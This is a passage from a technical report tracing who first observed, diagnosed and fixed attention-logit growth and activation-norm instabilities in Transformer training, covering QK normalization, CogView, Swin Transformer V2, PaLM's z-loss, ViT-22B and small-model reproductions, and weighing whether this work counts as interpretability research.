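# Who discovered attention-logit and activation-norm instabilities in Transformer training

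## What attention logits and activation norms are, and what counts as discovering an instability

Attention logits and activation norms are quantities inside a Transformer, the neural network design used in today's language models and many image models. An attention logit is a score that controls how much one piece of the input draws on another. An activation norm is the length of the vector of numbers at one position in the network. Either can grow during training until the run breaks down. The loss, which measures the model's error, then rises instead of falling, and the team has to restart or abandon the run.

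Google researchers reported such a failure in 2023 while building ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). By 2025, Kimi K2's developers were tracking attention logits while training the language model and shrinking weights whenever a logit passed a threshold. Interpretability researchers also study numbers inside networks, many of them hoping to make AI safer. Whether their work helped discover such instabilities depends on what counts as discovering one and what counts as interpretability.

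### Inside a Transformer layer

A Transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Each layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the result as a running sum, the residual stream:

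h_L = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, each a is the output of an attention block, and each m is the output of a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention logit of one token for another is the dot product of the first token's query q with the second token's key k, divided by the square root of their number of entries d:

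z = q · k / √d

The softmax function then turns a token's logits into positive attention weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. The max logit, or S_max, is the largest attention logit in a head or layer over a batch of training examples. The Kimi team calls it "MaxLogit".

Layer normalization controls the size of activation vectors. In its simplest form, it divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare three places to put it. The original Transformer added each block's output to its input and normalized the sum (Post-LN). Many later models normalize only the input to each block and leave the sum unnormalized (Pre-LN). A few recent models normalize both the input to each block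 and its output before the addition (Peri-LN).

In the Pre-LN arrangement, the attention block reads a vector of standard size, so a long residual vector does not by itself produce a long query. The query's length is at most that standard size times the spectral norm of the query matrix, which is its largest singular value and the most it can stretch a vector. The residual stream can therefore grow a hundredfold without the logits growing, and the logits can explode even when the residual stream has an ordinary length. These are separate problems, though they sometimes occur in the same run.

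### What a large logit does

In this example, a token's attention logits for three other tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the attention weights and how they change when all three logits grow by the same factor. The last column gives the slope of the largest weight, p, with respect to its own logit, which is p(1−p).

| Logits | Attention weights | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.22 |
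| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 0.999999998, 0.000000002, practically 0 | 0.000000002 |

At twenty times the original scale, the token attends to only one other token. Researchers call this attention entropy collapse, because the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread, falls to nearly zero. The more serious problem is the slope in the last column, which has shrunk by a factor of about a hundred million. Training follows this slope, so if the head has settled on the wrong token, almost no signal remains to move it. Because the logit is a product, the query and key each need to become only four and a half times longer to make it twenty times larger.

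The example needs two corrections. First, softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which means scores of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. So a high max logit is a warning sign rather than the damage itself, although longer queries and keys will usually widen the differences too. Second, softmax saturation can't fully explain the instability. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced softmax with a function that acts on each score separately, and the logit growth instability still occurred.

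This report refers repeatedly to three remedies. QK normalization, also called QK-norm or qk-layernorm, normalizes queries and keys before their dot product. Logit soft-capping passes each logit through a scaled tanh. With a cap of 50, a logit of 40 becomes about 33 and a logit of 1,000 becomes just under 50. QK-Clip, the Kimi method, shrinks a head's query and key weights after a training step if the max logit was too high, without changing the attention formula.

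A related failure affects the output logits, the final scores that a softmax converts into probabilities. Subtracting the same number from every output logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a shared drift does not affect the ordinary loss. Wortsman and colleagues show these logits becoming very negative late in training, which they call output logit divergence. The standard remedy, z-loss, adds a small penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which keeps the denominator near one.

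### Growth over depth and growth over training

"Growing activations" can mean that activations increase from the first layer to the last in one model, or from one training step to the next. Only growth over training steps can become uncontrolled as training continues.

Some of the growth in activation norms over depth comes simply from adding layer outputs together. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L layers each add an independent vector of length one, the sum has a length of about √L, because the squared lengths add up. A hundred layers would then give a length of about ten, or a hundred if the vectors all pointed the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that layer outputs can come close to pointing the same way early in training, when they still resemble the original token vector.

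Real models often go well beyond this. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, studied 16 pre-trained language models from nine families and report norms that rise by orders of magnitude with depth. They reject the common view that this is a defect. Their own design raises the variance of the residual stream to between 4 and 100 times the baseline's in a model of 1.3 billion parameters, and still trains stably at learning rates (the size of each training step) too high for the baseline. That experiment is stronger evidence than the survey, which includes only models that completed training and so cannot show how many runs failed because of large norms.

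*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) argues the opposite, using a mathematical analysis in which hidden states in the best Pre-LN solution grow without bound, gradients grow in proportion to them, and training becomes unstable as a result. The disagreement remains open, and is partly about which blocks receive the large vectors and how those blocks scale them. It helps to plot the size of hidden states against depth at several points in training, because a steep rise at one point is little evidence of danger unless it keeps getting steeper. In a Pre-LN model of 1.5 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that the variance of the hidden states rose linearly with depth at the start of training. By the time the model had seen 6.3 billion tokens, the rise had become exponential, with a risk of numbers too large for the hardware's format.

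Attention logits can grow over training steps without making a run unstable. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), a study of QK normalization in a memory-saving form of attention, plots a max logit that climbs ever more slowly and then levels off as the learned gains of the normalization increase. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for predictions from tables, reports that learned factors multiplying the attention logits kept growing in longer runs and larger models. Without QK normalization, abrupt jumps in the gradient and the loss followed. The paper also notes that some heads may do better by concentrating on a few relevant rows, which would be a reason for such factors to rise in healthy runs. Here, attention logit growth means a continued rise that can end in divergence, so a rising curve has to be read together with what happens to the loss afterward.

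### Slow divergence and loss spikes

Wortsman and colleagues study only instabilities that lead to slow divergence, not fast loss spikes, in which the loss jumps and often recovers. The cause of spikes is fairly well understood. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature λ, one step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If η exceeds 2/λ, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away than it started. The weights then bounce around until they reach a flatter region, where the same learning rate is safe and training resumes. Most Transformer training uses optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight, which have a different threshold but behave similarly.

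A run with growing attention logits may not correct itself in this way. In the ViT-22B work, the loss diverged after a few thousand steps in models with around 8 billion parameters. The two kinds of failure are not always clearly distinct, though. In the Kumo runs, values inside the network climbed slowly until the loss suddenly jumped, which could pass for an ordinary spike on a loss curve. Telling the cases apart requires an internal diagnostic, a quantity measured inside the network during training, alongside the loss.

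### Five acts of discovery

To say that somebody "discovered" attention logit growth can mean any of five things:

1. observing the symptom, usually a loss that diverges;
2. tracing the symptom to a quantity inside the network;
3. finding a change that prevents it;
4. reproducing the failure under controlled conditions and explaining it;
5. making the measurement routine, so that later runs log it and act on it.

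Different people can observe an instability, find its cause and fix it, and not always in that order. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, saw the loss diverge and traced it to very large attention logits and nearly one-hot attention weights, but they took their remedy, QK normalization, from then-unpublished work by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. (Later papers often cite the ViT-22B report under the name of another core contributor, Mostafa Dehghani.) A version of QK normalization existed about three years before the ViT-22B diagnosis was published; *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) credits the technique to Henry and colleagues in 2020.

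Credit can also be split within a single paper. According to the contribution statement in Wortsman and colleagues' study, Gilmer ran the initial experiments showing that small models reproduce attention logit growth at high learning rates, while Wortsman led the project and ran the reported experiments. Anyone who credits the discovery to one laboratory or field needs to specify which act they mean.

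### Training teams, interpretability and safety

Here, a training team is a group whose stated task is to train a model or improve how models are trained. Interpretability research is work whose stated aim is to explain how a trained network represents information or computes. Barez and colleagues similarly describe the field as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Interpretability research is safety-motivated if its authors give reducing risks from AI as a reason for the work. Not all of it is, since Barez and colleagues treat scientific curiosity as a motive in its own right. All three definitions rely on stated aims because readers can check these more easily than private motives.

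The labels have to apply to pieces of work rather than careers, because the same person can do more than one kind of research. Gilmer co-wrote the ViT-22B report and the small-model study. In 2018 he also co-wrote "Sanity checks for saliency maps", a critical test of methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. That paper is interpretability research by any definition, but it doesn't make everything he did later interpretability research.

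Researchers disagree about whether logging a maximum counts as interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability", the study of a model's internal computation. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, including activations or weights, so a plot of the max logit would qualify. The narrow technical sense requires a causal mechanism, which a logged number does not supply. The other two senses are cultural, one covering only work from the mechanistic interpretability community and the other covering all interpretability research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are stricter still and ask for falsifiable explanations that trace a causal chain through real parts of the model. Usage has also changed over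 time. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing, which trains a simple classifier on a network's activations, is older than the term "mechanistic" but is now often described that way.

In the interpretability literature, the closest concept to the max logit is probably what Barez and colleagues call a progress measure, a single number computed from a model's internals that changes steadily as some mechanism forms. Researchers typically derive it by working out the finished mechanism and then going back through saved copies of the model. The max logit is also a single internal number that people follow through training, but at ViT-22B it came from an effort to fix a failing run. The broad technical sense of interpretability would ignore this difference and count every engineer who logs activations as an interpretability researcher. That would settle the question of credit by definition,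 whereas the test of stated aims leaves it open to evidence.

That evidence has a gap, however, because academic papers from the months when ViT-22B and the small-model study appeared could have drawn on mechanistic interpretability work without citing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023.

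## Reports from large training runs up to ViT-22B

Parts of what Djolonga and colleagues reported about ViT-22B in February 2023 had been published more than two years earlier. Other researchers had already published QK normalization, encountered attention scores too large for the number format they used, and noticed that a few pairs of image patches dominated the attention maps of big models. Djolonga and colleagues added the link between growing attention logits, one-hot attention and a diverging loss.

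### QK normalization without a failing run

In *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020) tried to improve machine translation for language pairs with little training data, such as Galician and English. Their models had 31 to 48 million parameters and took 6 to 38 hours to train, so this was a small project even for 2020.

Henry and colleagues worried about the softmax because it responds to absolute differences between logits. Logits of 760, 752 and 750 give the top token 99.96% of the attention, although they differ by little more than 1%. Dot products have no upper limit, and long vectors easily produce such gaps. The team conjectured that a few large scores leave the other tokens with almost no attention, which restricts the attention patterns a head can learn.

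Their method divides each query and key by its own length. The dot product then equals the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. That range is too narrow on its own, because a softmax over it can never give one token more than about 7.4 times (e²) the weight of another, and a head could not ignore anything. They therefore multiply the cosine by a learned number g instead of dividing by √d:

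z = g · cos(q, k), with g starting at log₂(L² − L)

Here L is the 97.5th percentile of sequence length in the training data. It ranged from 72 to 79 tokens, so g starts at about 12.4. A token whose key points in the same direction as the query can then receive roughly 240,000 times the weight of a token whose key is at a right angle to the query, so heads can still concentrate sharply.

Across five language pairs, the new models scored an average of 0.928 points higher than the earlier system on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of QK normalization, because the earlier system also used a different layer normalization. Its developers had credited that variant with about 0.3 points, so dropping it probably lowered the new models' scores, and the gain from QK normalization may be larger than 0.928 points.

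Henry and colleagues give little evidence from inside the network. They show heatmaps of four heads from one layer of a separate German-to-English model. With normalization, the heads spread their attention more widely instead of concentrating it on a few tokens. The authors concede that this comparison is "obviously not systematic". They report no diverging run and no measurements of logits over training.

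They performed only one of the five acts of discovery, finding a change that prevents the problem, and they did so before anyone had published a report of the failure. They also had a plausible guess about the mechanism. The paper mentions interpretability research at the end, as future work rather than as the source of the idea. They planned to study what normalized heads learn by adapting methods from a 2019 analysis of attention in the language model BERT.

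### CogView and numbers too large to represent

In *CogView* (May 2021), Ding, Yang and colleagues describe training a 4-billion-parameter Transformer to generate images from Chinese text. They used 512 GPUs and FP16, a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. With an ordinary Pre-LN design, the loss became NaN ("not a number") within 1,000 iterations. They call stabilizing the training the most challenging part of the project.

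They traced the overflow to two operations, the final layer normalization and attention. Layer normalization squares its inputs to compute a variance. Outputs of the deep layers reached 10,000 to 100,000, and squaring even 256 overflows in FP16. In attention, the scores could grow much larger than the entries of the vectors that produced them.

Their remedy for both, Precision Bottleneck Relaxation or PB-Relax, rearranges the arithmetic so that the large numbers never appear. Before the layer normalization, it divides the vector by its largest entry, which leaves the normalized result the same. In attention, it computes the scores at a fraction 1/α of their size, subtracts the largest, and multiplies by α afterward:

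softmax(z) = softmax(α · (z/α − max(z/α))), with α = 32, for example

Both sides give identical attention weights because softmax depends only on differences between scores. With PB-Relax, scores of up to about two million fit into FP16. But it prevents only numerical overflow, so the logits can still grow and a head can still become one-hot. QK normalization, by contrast, changes the attention weights themselves.

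A further change, Sandwich-LN, addresses the growth of activations by normalizing each block's output as well as its input. Later work calls this arrangement Peri-LN. Ding and colleagues reasoned that layer normalization outputs a vector of roughly fixed length, about 50 in CogView. If a few entries of the input are much larger than the rest, they stay large in the output, at values of 10 to 100. The block magnifies these entries and adds them back to the residual stream, so the next layer receives an even more uneven vector.

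Because training many large models to check these ideas "is not realistic", the CogView team built a toy version with 64 layers, a width of 1,024, a batch size of 4 and very high learning rates of 0.01 or 0.1. Without Sandwich-LN, the toy models overflowed in the residual stream. Without PB-Relax, they overflowed in attention. Only models with both kept training. This controlled small-model reproduction came two years before the better-known one by Wortsman and colleagues, but it reproduced overflow rather than the slow divergence seen at ViT-22B. The two changes also worked in CogView itself and in a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

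Ding and colleagues write that OpenAI had already met such trouble with its text-to-image model DALL-E, released shortly before, whose values and gradients differed enormously in scale between layers. The DALL-E team tolerated these differences by scaling the loss separately for each block and keeping sensitive parameters in 32-bit precision.

An appendix to the CogView paper reports that in layer 38 of 48, where attention scores were largest, the scores differed greatly between heads but varied little within any one head. Ding and colleagues give this as the reason attention did not degenerate despite the large scores. An offset shared by all of a head's scores cancels in the softmax, so CogView had a very high max logit without attention entropy collapse. Although its developers were looking at the same quantity two years before ViT-22B, they should not be credited with discovering the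 ViT-22B failure.

The same appendix also comes closer to interpretability than anything else in the reports up to ViT-22B. It shows heads that attend a fixed number of image rows back, and heads that pick out an apple or purple flowers named in the text. Many heads in the last layers attend mostly to separator tokens, which the authors suspect is a way for a head to do nothing, as an earlier analysis of BERT had proposed. Their stated aim is to explore how the model's attention works, so this part counts as interpretability research by the test of stated aims. But the attention maps come from inference, when the model was generating images, and the authors attribute their diagnosis of the overflow to analyzing "the dynamics of training". The interpretability work was secondary to training the model, and the team used its plot of score sizes to supplement a fix it had already described.

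### Swin Transformer V2 and activations that grow with depth

In November 2021, *Swin Transformer V2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues) described a failure at a much smaller size. The Microsoft researchers wanted to enlarge Swin, an image model that computes attention within local windows. They eventually reached 3 billion parameters, but with the original design they could not finish training a model with 658 million.

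"Swin Transformer V2: Scaling Up Capacity and Resolution" reports the amplitude of the activations at every layer in models of increasing size. In the larger models, the deep layers had far larger activations than the early ones, and the ratio between the highest and lowest amplitude reached 10,000. The paper attributes this to raw block outputs accumulating in the residual stream of a Pre-LN model, and infers that the discrepancy between layers causes the instability.

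That inference is weaker than the measurement. The curves show growth over depth at a single point in training, which also occurs in many healthy models. The data for the 658-million-parameter model come from a copy saved at 40 epochs (passes through the training data), before the run crashed. That model was also trained on unlabeled images, while the smaller ones were trained to classify, so size is not the only difference.

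To fix this, Liu and colleagues moved the normalization from the input of each block to its output, just before the output is added to the residual stream. They considered normalizing both, as CogView does, but rejected this because they thought so many normalization layers would sacrifice representation power. Ding and colleagues had found that normalizing both had a negligible effect on convergence in a model with 500 million parameters. For their largest model, Liu and colleagues also normalized the residual stream after every six blocks.

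Moving the normalization seems to have made another problem worse. Liu and colleagues found that a few pairs of pixels often dominated the attention maps of some blocks and heads in large models, especially with the new arrangement. A likely reason is that an attention block without normalized input receives the residual vector at its full length, so the queries and keys grow with it. Attention logits then depend on activation norms, whereas in a Pre-LN model the normalization keeps them separate.

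Their answer was scaled cosine attention:

z = cos(q, k)/τ + B

Here B is a term for the relative position of the two patches, and τ is a learned number, separate for each head and layer. τ must stay above 0.01, so the cosine part of the logit cannot exceed 100. Apart from B and this limit, the formula is the same as in the 2020 translation paper, with 1/τ in place of g.

Liu and colleagues observed concentrated attention in large models and prevented it by normalizing queries and keys, 15 months before the ViT-22B report. However, they attributed the crash to activation amplitudes, not to concentrated attention. Their main evidence does not separate the two explanations, because the training curves for the 658-million-parameter model compare the old design with the complete new one, which combines the moved normalization, cosine attention and a new way of encoding position. Any of these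 changes could have helped prevent the crash.

### PaLM's output logits and loss spikes

In April 2022, Chowdhery and colleagues presented PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, far more than any of the models above. Its developers contributed a remedy for problems with output logits and a workaround for loss spikes. Neither concerns attention logits, though later papers often discuss all three problems together.

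Wortsman and colleagues credit the PaLM team with reporting output logit divergence and proposing z-loss against it. With Z for the denominator of the output softmax, the penalty is:

z-loss = 0.0001 · (log Z)²

The penalty on log Z is weak near zero and becomes strong only when something has gone wrong. A drift to log Z = −10 adds only 0.01 to the loss, but a drift to −100 adds 1, which is a lot for a language model. Because the penalty uses an internal quantity, the PaLM team both traced a failure in the output layer and found a change that prevents it. The output and attention problems need separate treatment, since the small models in which Wortsman and colleagues reproduced output logit divergence already used QK normalization.

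*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) recounts that the PaLM team dealt with loss spikes by restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model and skipping some of the data. This workaround requires only a loss curve and saved copies, and it gets a run past a spike without identifying any cause inside the network.

Researchers understand the overshooting mechanism in simple cases, but why such spikes occur in very large runs remains uncertain. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* illustrates the mechanism with a model of two weights whose product has to match a target. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the stability limit of 2/0.95, or about 2.11. The paper lists as an open problem whether the spikes in large pretraining runs have the same origin.

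Workarounds of this kind were still in use in 2025. *Every FLOP Counts (2025)*, a report on the 300-billion-parameter language model Ling, describes a system that detects a spike, skips the affected update and mixes the same data back into later batches at random. Ling's developers found spikes difficult to eliminate completely. Spikes lasting a few steps did little harm, but longer ones could push benchmark results close to chance. Skipping data is a suitable fix when the failure depends on a particular combination of batch and optimizer state. It is unlikely to help when the query and key weights have been growing for thousands of steps, because they would probably keep growing after a restart.

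### ViT-22B and the climbing attention logits

Before ViT-22B, the largest dense vision Transformer was ViT-e, with 3.9 billion parameters. When Djolonga and colleagues scaled the standard design further, they kept the learning rate at 0.001 with the Adam optimizer. The loss fell normally at first, but within 2,000 steps it had begun to rise steadily.

They then looked at the attention logits of a model with 8 billion parameters and found that the logits had quickly grown to more than 50,000 in magnitude. Attention weights became one-hot after the softmax, and the loss and gradients became unstable. The original report describes this failure at around 8 billion parameters, although later accounts, including that of Wortsman and colleagues, place it in the 22-billion-parameter model. ViT-22B itself was trained with the remedy.

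A logit of 50,000 is also close to the FP16 limit of 65,504. If the same model had been trained in FP16, slightly larger logits would have overflowed to infinity, and its developers might have seen a sudden NaN, as CogView's did, instead of a slowly rising loss. The number format partly determines which symptom a team sees, and therefore which failure it thinks it has found.

The remedy was QK normalization, with layer normalization (LN) as the normalizing step:

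attention weights = softmax( LN(XW_Q) · LN(XW_K)ᵀ / √d )

X holds the input vectors, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. With gains of one, layer normalization gives every query and key a length of √d. Their dot product therefore cannot exceed d, and the logit, which is the dot product divided by √d, cannot exceed √d. ViT-22B divides a width of 6,144 among 48 heads, so d is 128 and the limit is about 11.3. The learned gains can raise this limit during training.

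The remedies up to 2023 differ a good deal in how tightly they hold the logits:

| Remedy | Largest possible attention logit |
|---|---|
| Cosine times g (Henry and colleagues) | g, which starts near 12.4 and can grow |
| PB-Relax (Ding and colleagues) | No limit |
| Scaled cosine attention (Liu and colleagues) | 100, plus the position term |
| Layer normalization of queries and keys (Djolonga and colleagues) | About 11.3 in ViT-22B with gains of one, more if the gains grow |

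Djolonga and colleagues plotted the 8-billion-parameter model with and without normalization. Logits climbed and training diverged only in the run without it. This is better evidence about attention logits than the earlier reports offer, because the researchers tracked the logits during training and also tested a change that limits them. The comparison supports their conclusion that very large logits caused the instability, but it doesn't explain why the logits grew. Normalization also does more than limit the logits, because it changes the gradients that reach the query and key weights.

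The researchers who built the original vision Transformers lowered the learning rate as their models grew, from 0.001 to 0.0004 for ViT-H. In the report, Djolonga and colleagues explain this as a way of avoiding the instability. If they are right, the smaller learning rate made the problem go away, so vision researchers went about two years without tracing it to attention.

That workaround had a drawback. Djolonga and colleagues retrained smaller models, up to ViT-L, under the old recipe and under a new one with QK normalization and a constant learning rate of 0.001. The new recipe's advantage grew with model size. They think the higher learning rate is the likely reason, which is sensible, though the recipes also differed in numerical precision. ViT-22B trained at a peak learning rate of 0.001 for 177,000 steps on 1,024 of Google's TPU v4 chips.

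### The unpublished study behind the remedy

The ViT-22B report cites "Intriguing Properties of Transformer Training Instabilities" by Justin Gilmer, Andrea Schioppa and Jeremy Cohen as the source of its remedy, dating it 2023 and marking it "To appear". Gilmer also co-wrote the ViT-22B report, which thanks Cohen. The report does not cite the 2020 translation paper, CogView or Swin Transformer V2. The ViT-22B team may have been unaware of these precedents or thought them too distant to cite.

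The study seems never to have been published. When Wortsman and colleagues released their paper in the autumn of 2023, a footnote still described the work as "currently unpublished investigations". The version published at ICLR in 2024 dropped the footnote and cited "Gilmer et al." without a year. The computer science bibliography dblp lists nothing by Cohen for 2023 and, for 2024, only a paper about how optimizers behave. ML Anthology's *Cohen, Jeremy* lists one paper with Gilmer from 2023, a workshop version of "Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability", which the two had already released in 2022. Bibliographies miss internal documents and informal posts, so the results may have circulated in some other form.

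Gilmer, Schioppa and Cohen evidently knew that normalizing queries and keys helps, but outsiders cannot check what they measured or when. They may have traced an instability to the attention logits before the ViT-22B team did, or found the remedy while studying something else. Since Gilmer took part in both projects, the two may not have been clearly separate even at the time.

The published work around the missing study suggests that it belongs to research on optimization. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instabilities of Deep Learning Models* (2022), Gilmer and colleagues argued that many remedies for instability work in the same way, by letting training avoid or leave regions where the loss curves sharply. Warmup, a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training, could improve stability as much as batch or layer normalization. Gilmer had earlier co-written an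 interpretability paper, but this work mainly measured the curvature of the loss rather than what parts of the network represent.

Later authors have mostly divided the credit between published papers, without mentioning the unpublished study. *Taming Curvature* (2026) attributes QK normalization to the 2020 translation paper. Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, cite the ViT-22B report for the growth of attention logits. This division is fair as a record of publication. Wortsman and colleagues are less fair when they write that the ViT-22B report "proposed" QK normalization, because Djolonga and colleagues had said they took it from someone else.

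### What single runs can establish

These reports are limited because large runs are too expensive to repeat. Researchers would normally want to run each design several times from different random starting points and change one thing at a time. But CogView's developers tested their fixes one by one only in toy models, and the Swin researchers compared two designs that differed in several ways. The evidence for logit growth in ViT-22B comes mainly from a single model size. A fix that stabilized one run may have worked partly because of that run's data, learning rate or number format.

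Training teams also have little reason to report a failure they avoided. Lowering the learning rate for ViT-H looked like ordinary tuning until a later team connected it to attention logits. Other teams may have restarted a run with a changed setting without examining the network's internals. Teams that never found a fix had no finished model to write about. The dates from 2020 to 2023 therefore establish who published first, but somebody at a company or university could well have seen attention logits explode earlier without publishing it.

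## Controlled experiments that reproduced the instabilities in small models

Few laboratories could have repeated the ViT-22B experiments, which needed models of around 8 billion parameters. By the autumn of 2023, two groups had produced similar failures in models small enough to train many times. Researchers at Apple tracked the entropy of attention weights, and researchers at Google DeepMind tracked the max logit. Both groups wanted to make training more reliable, not to explain what a trained network represents, so by their stated aims this was training research.

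### Attention entropy collapse

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, measured how widely each token spreads its attention. For a token with attention weights A₁ to A_T, the entropy is:

Ent = −(A₁ log A₁ + A₂ log A₂ + … + A_T log A_T)

For 100 tokens, attention entropy ranges from zero, when all attention is on one token, to log 100, or about 4.6, when it is spread evenly. The Apple team plotted the entropy, averaged over tokens, heads and examples, while training a well-tuned vision Transformer. The loss oscillated early in training, just as the entropy dipped. When the team doubled the learning rate, the entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

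The Apple team released its paper in March 2023, a month after the ViT-22B report, and does not cite it. The two groups probably arrived at one-hot attention independently. The Apple team came to it from research on optimization. They describe attention entropy as a proxy for sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, and cite work by Gilmer and Cohen on how sharpness limits the learning rate. Measuring sharpness in a large network takes a lot of extra computation, whereas the forward pass already computes the attention weights.

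A separate problem could disturb both attention entropy and loss. To test this, Zhai and colleagues trained ViT-B, a standard vision Transformer, on the ImageNet photograph collection for 100 epochs and abruptly multiplied every attention logit by ten at a chosen epoch. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, the entropy in the first block dropped sharply. Sharpness rose above 38/η, the stability threshold for Adam with its usual momentum setting at learning rate η, and training became unstable. The same change at epoch 50 lowered the entropy less and left sharpness below the threshold, and the model recovered, though with reduced accuracy.

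The size of the change also mattered. At epoch 10, dividing the logits by a number below 0.15 destabilized the run, but dividing them by anything between 0.16 and 1 did not. As a control, the team divided the logits by 100, which makes attention almost uniform. Accuracy fell but training stayed stable, so an abrupt change alone is not enough to cause the failure.

The intervention is good evidence that one-hot attention can destabilize an otherwise stable run. Yet the paper concludes that it is "unclear if there is a causal relationship" between entropy collapse and instability. That conclusion seems too cautious for the experiment but reasonable for ordinary training. A sudden tenfold jump in every layer is unlike growth over thousands of steps, and the experiment doesn't explain why logits grow without intervention.

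Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with a rescaled version:

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) · W

Here σ(W) is the spectral norm of W, and γ is a single learned number that usually starts at one. The matrix the network uses therefore has spectral norm γ. Adam changes every entry of a matrix at each step, and in a large matrix these changes can add up to a big increase in spectral norm. With σReparam, the norm can change only as fast as γ does. The method slows the growth of logits but doesn't cap them, because γ can still rise.

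To test how fragile the usual training recipe was, the team trained ViT-B with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. All but the default diverged. With σReparam on every linear layer and the layer normalizations removed, all eight converged, at an average accuracy of 81.4%. The learned γ was essential for accuracy. In a separate comparison, fixing the spectral norm at one kept training stable but gave an accuracy of only 69.8%, against 82.2% for σReparam.

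The team tested depth more directly with translation models. They trained each design three times from different random starting points, and used the same number of layers in the encoder, which reads the source text, as in the decoder, which writes the translation. DeepNorm is a version of Post-LN that rescales the residual stream so that very deep models can train. The table shows how many of the three runs failed.

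| Design | 6 + 6 layers | 18 + 18 | 50 + 50 | 100 + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-LN | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Post-LN with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepNorm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepNorm with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy collapse accompanied the failed Post-LN run at 18 layers and both failed DeepNorm runs. The deepest Post-LN models failed even with σReparam, but because of vanishing gradients rather than entropy collapse. A 50-layer DeepNorm model recovered from a small entropy collapse, so collapse does not always end in divergence. The stability from σReparam came with a lower test score at 50 layers, where DeepNorm scored 29.2 BLEU without it and 28.3 with it.

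Language modeling was the only task that caused no trouble. A 32-layer model trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text showed no instability even without σReparam. Zhai and colleagues suggest that collapse is less likely in language models because each token can attend only to earlier ones. However, they had tested only one well-tuned baseline, and the next experiments produced runaway attention logits in this kind of model.

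### Raising the learning rate instead of the model size

Wortsman and colleagues tested whether small models fail at high learning rates in the same way that large models fail at ordinary ones. They trained language models similar to GPT-2 on web text. Most runs used models with between a few million and 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used models with 4.8 billion. A standard run took 100,000 steps, each on 256 sequences of 512 tokens, for about 13 billion tokens in all. They used the AdamW optimizer and repeated each experiment at seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3.

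Gilmer proposed plotting the final loss against the learning rate for models of different sizes. To summarize each curve in one number, the team defined learning-rate sensitivity:

sensitivity = average over η of [ min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ* ]

ℓ(η) is the final loss on held-out text at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the best loss at any of the rates. The minimum means that a run which diverges counts only as badly as one that learned nothing.

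For example, a model that guesses evenly among the 32,101 entries of the vocabulary has a loss of about 10.4. Suppose training brings the loss down to 3 at four of the seven learning rates and diverges at the other three. The sensitivity is then 3 × 7.4 / 7, or about 3.2. A model that reaches 3 at every rate scores zero. A model that learns nothing at any rate also scores zero, so Wortsman and colleagues advise reading the number together with the full curves. The sensitivity is also meaningless for any change that alters what the learning rate does, such as taking its square root before use.

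Without QK normalization, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. This is what one would expect if ViT-22B's developers had run into the learning-rate limit for their model's size. With QK normalization, the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained to a low loss even at a learning rate of 0.3, 300 times ViT-22B's peak rate. The team also plotted the max logit for two models, one about a thousand times larger than the other, and both diverged without QK normalization.

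The small models thus diverged as ViT-22B had, with the same abnormal quantity inside the network, and the same fix worked. Together, these similarities are much stronger evidence of the same instability than divergence alone, since nearly any model diverges if the learning rate is high enough.

High learning rates also produced output logit divergence, including in a model with 2.4 million parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.1; PaLM is about 225,000 times larger. Without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the divergence appeared at all model sizes, and adding z-loss prevented it. Weight decay also helped in the larger models.

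### What makes the logits grow

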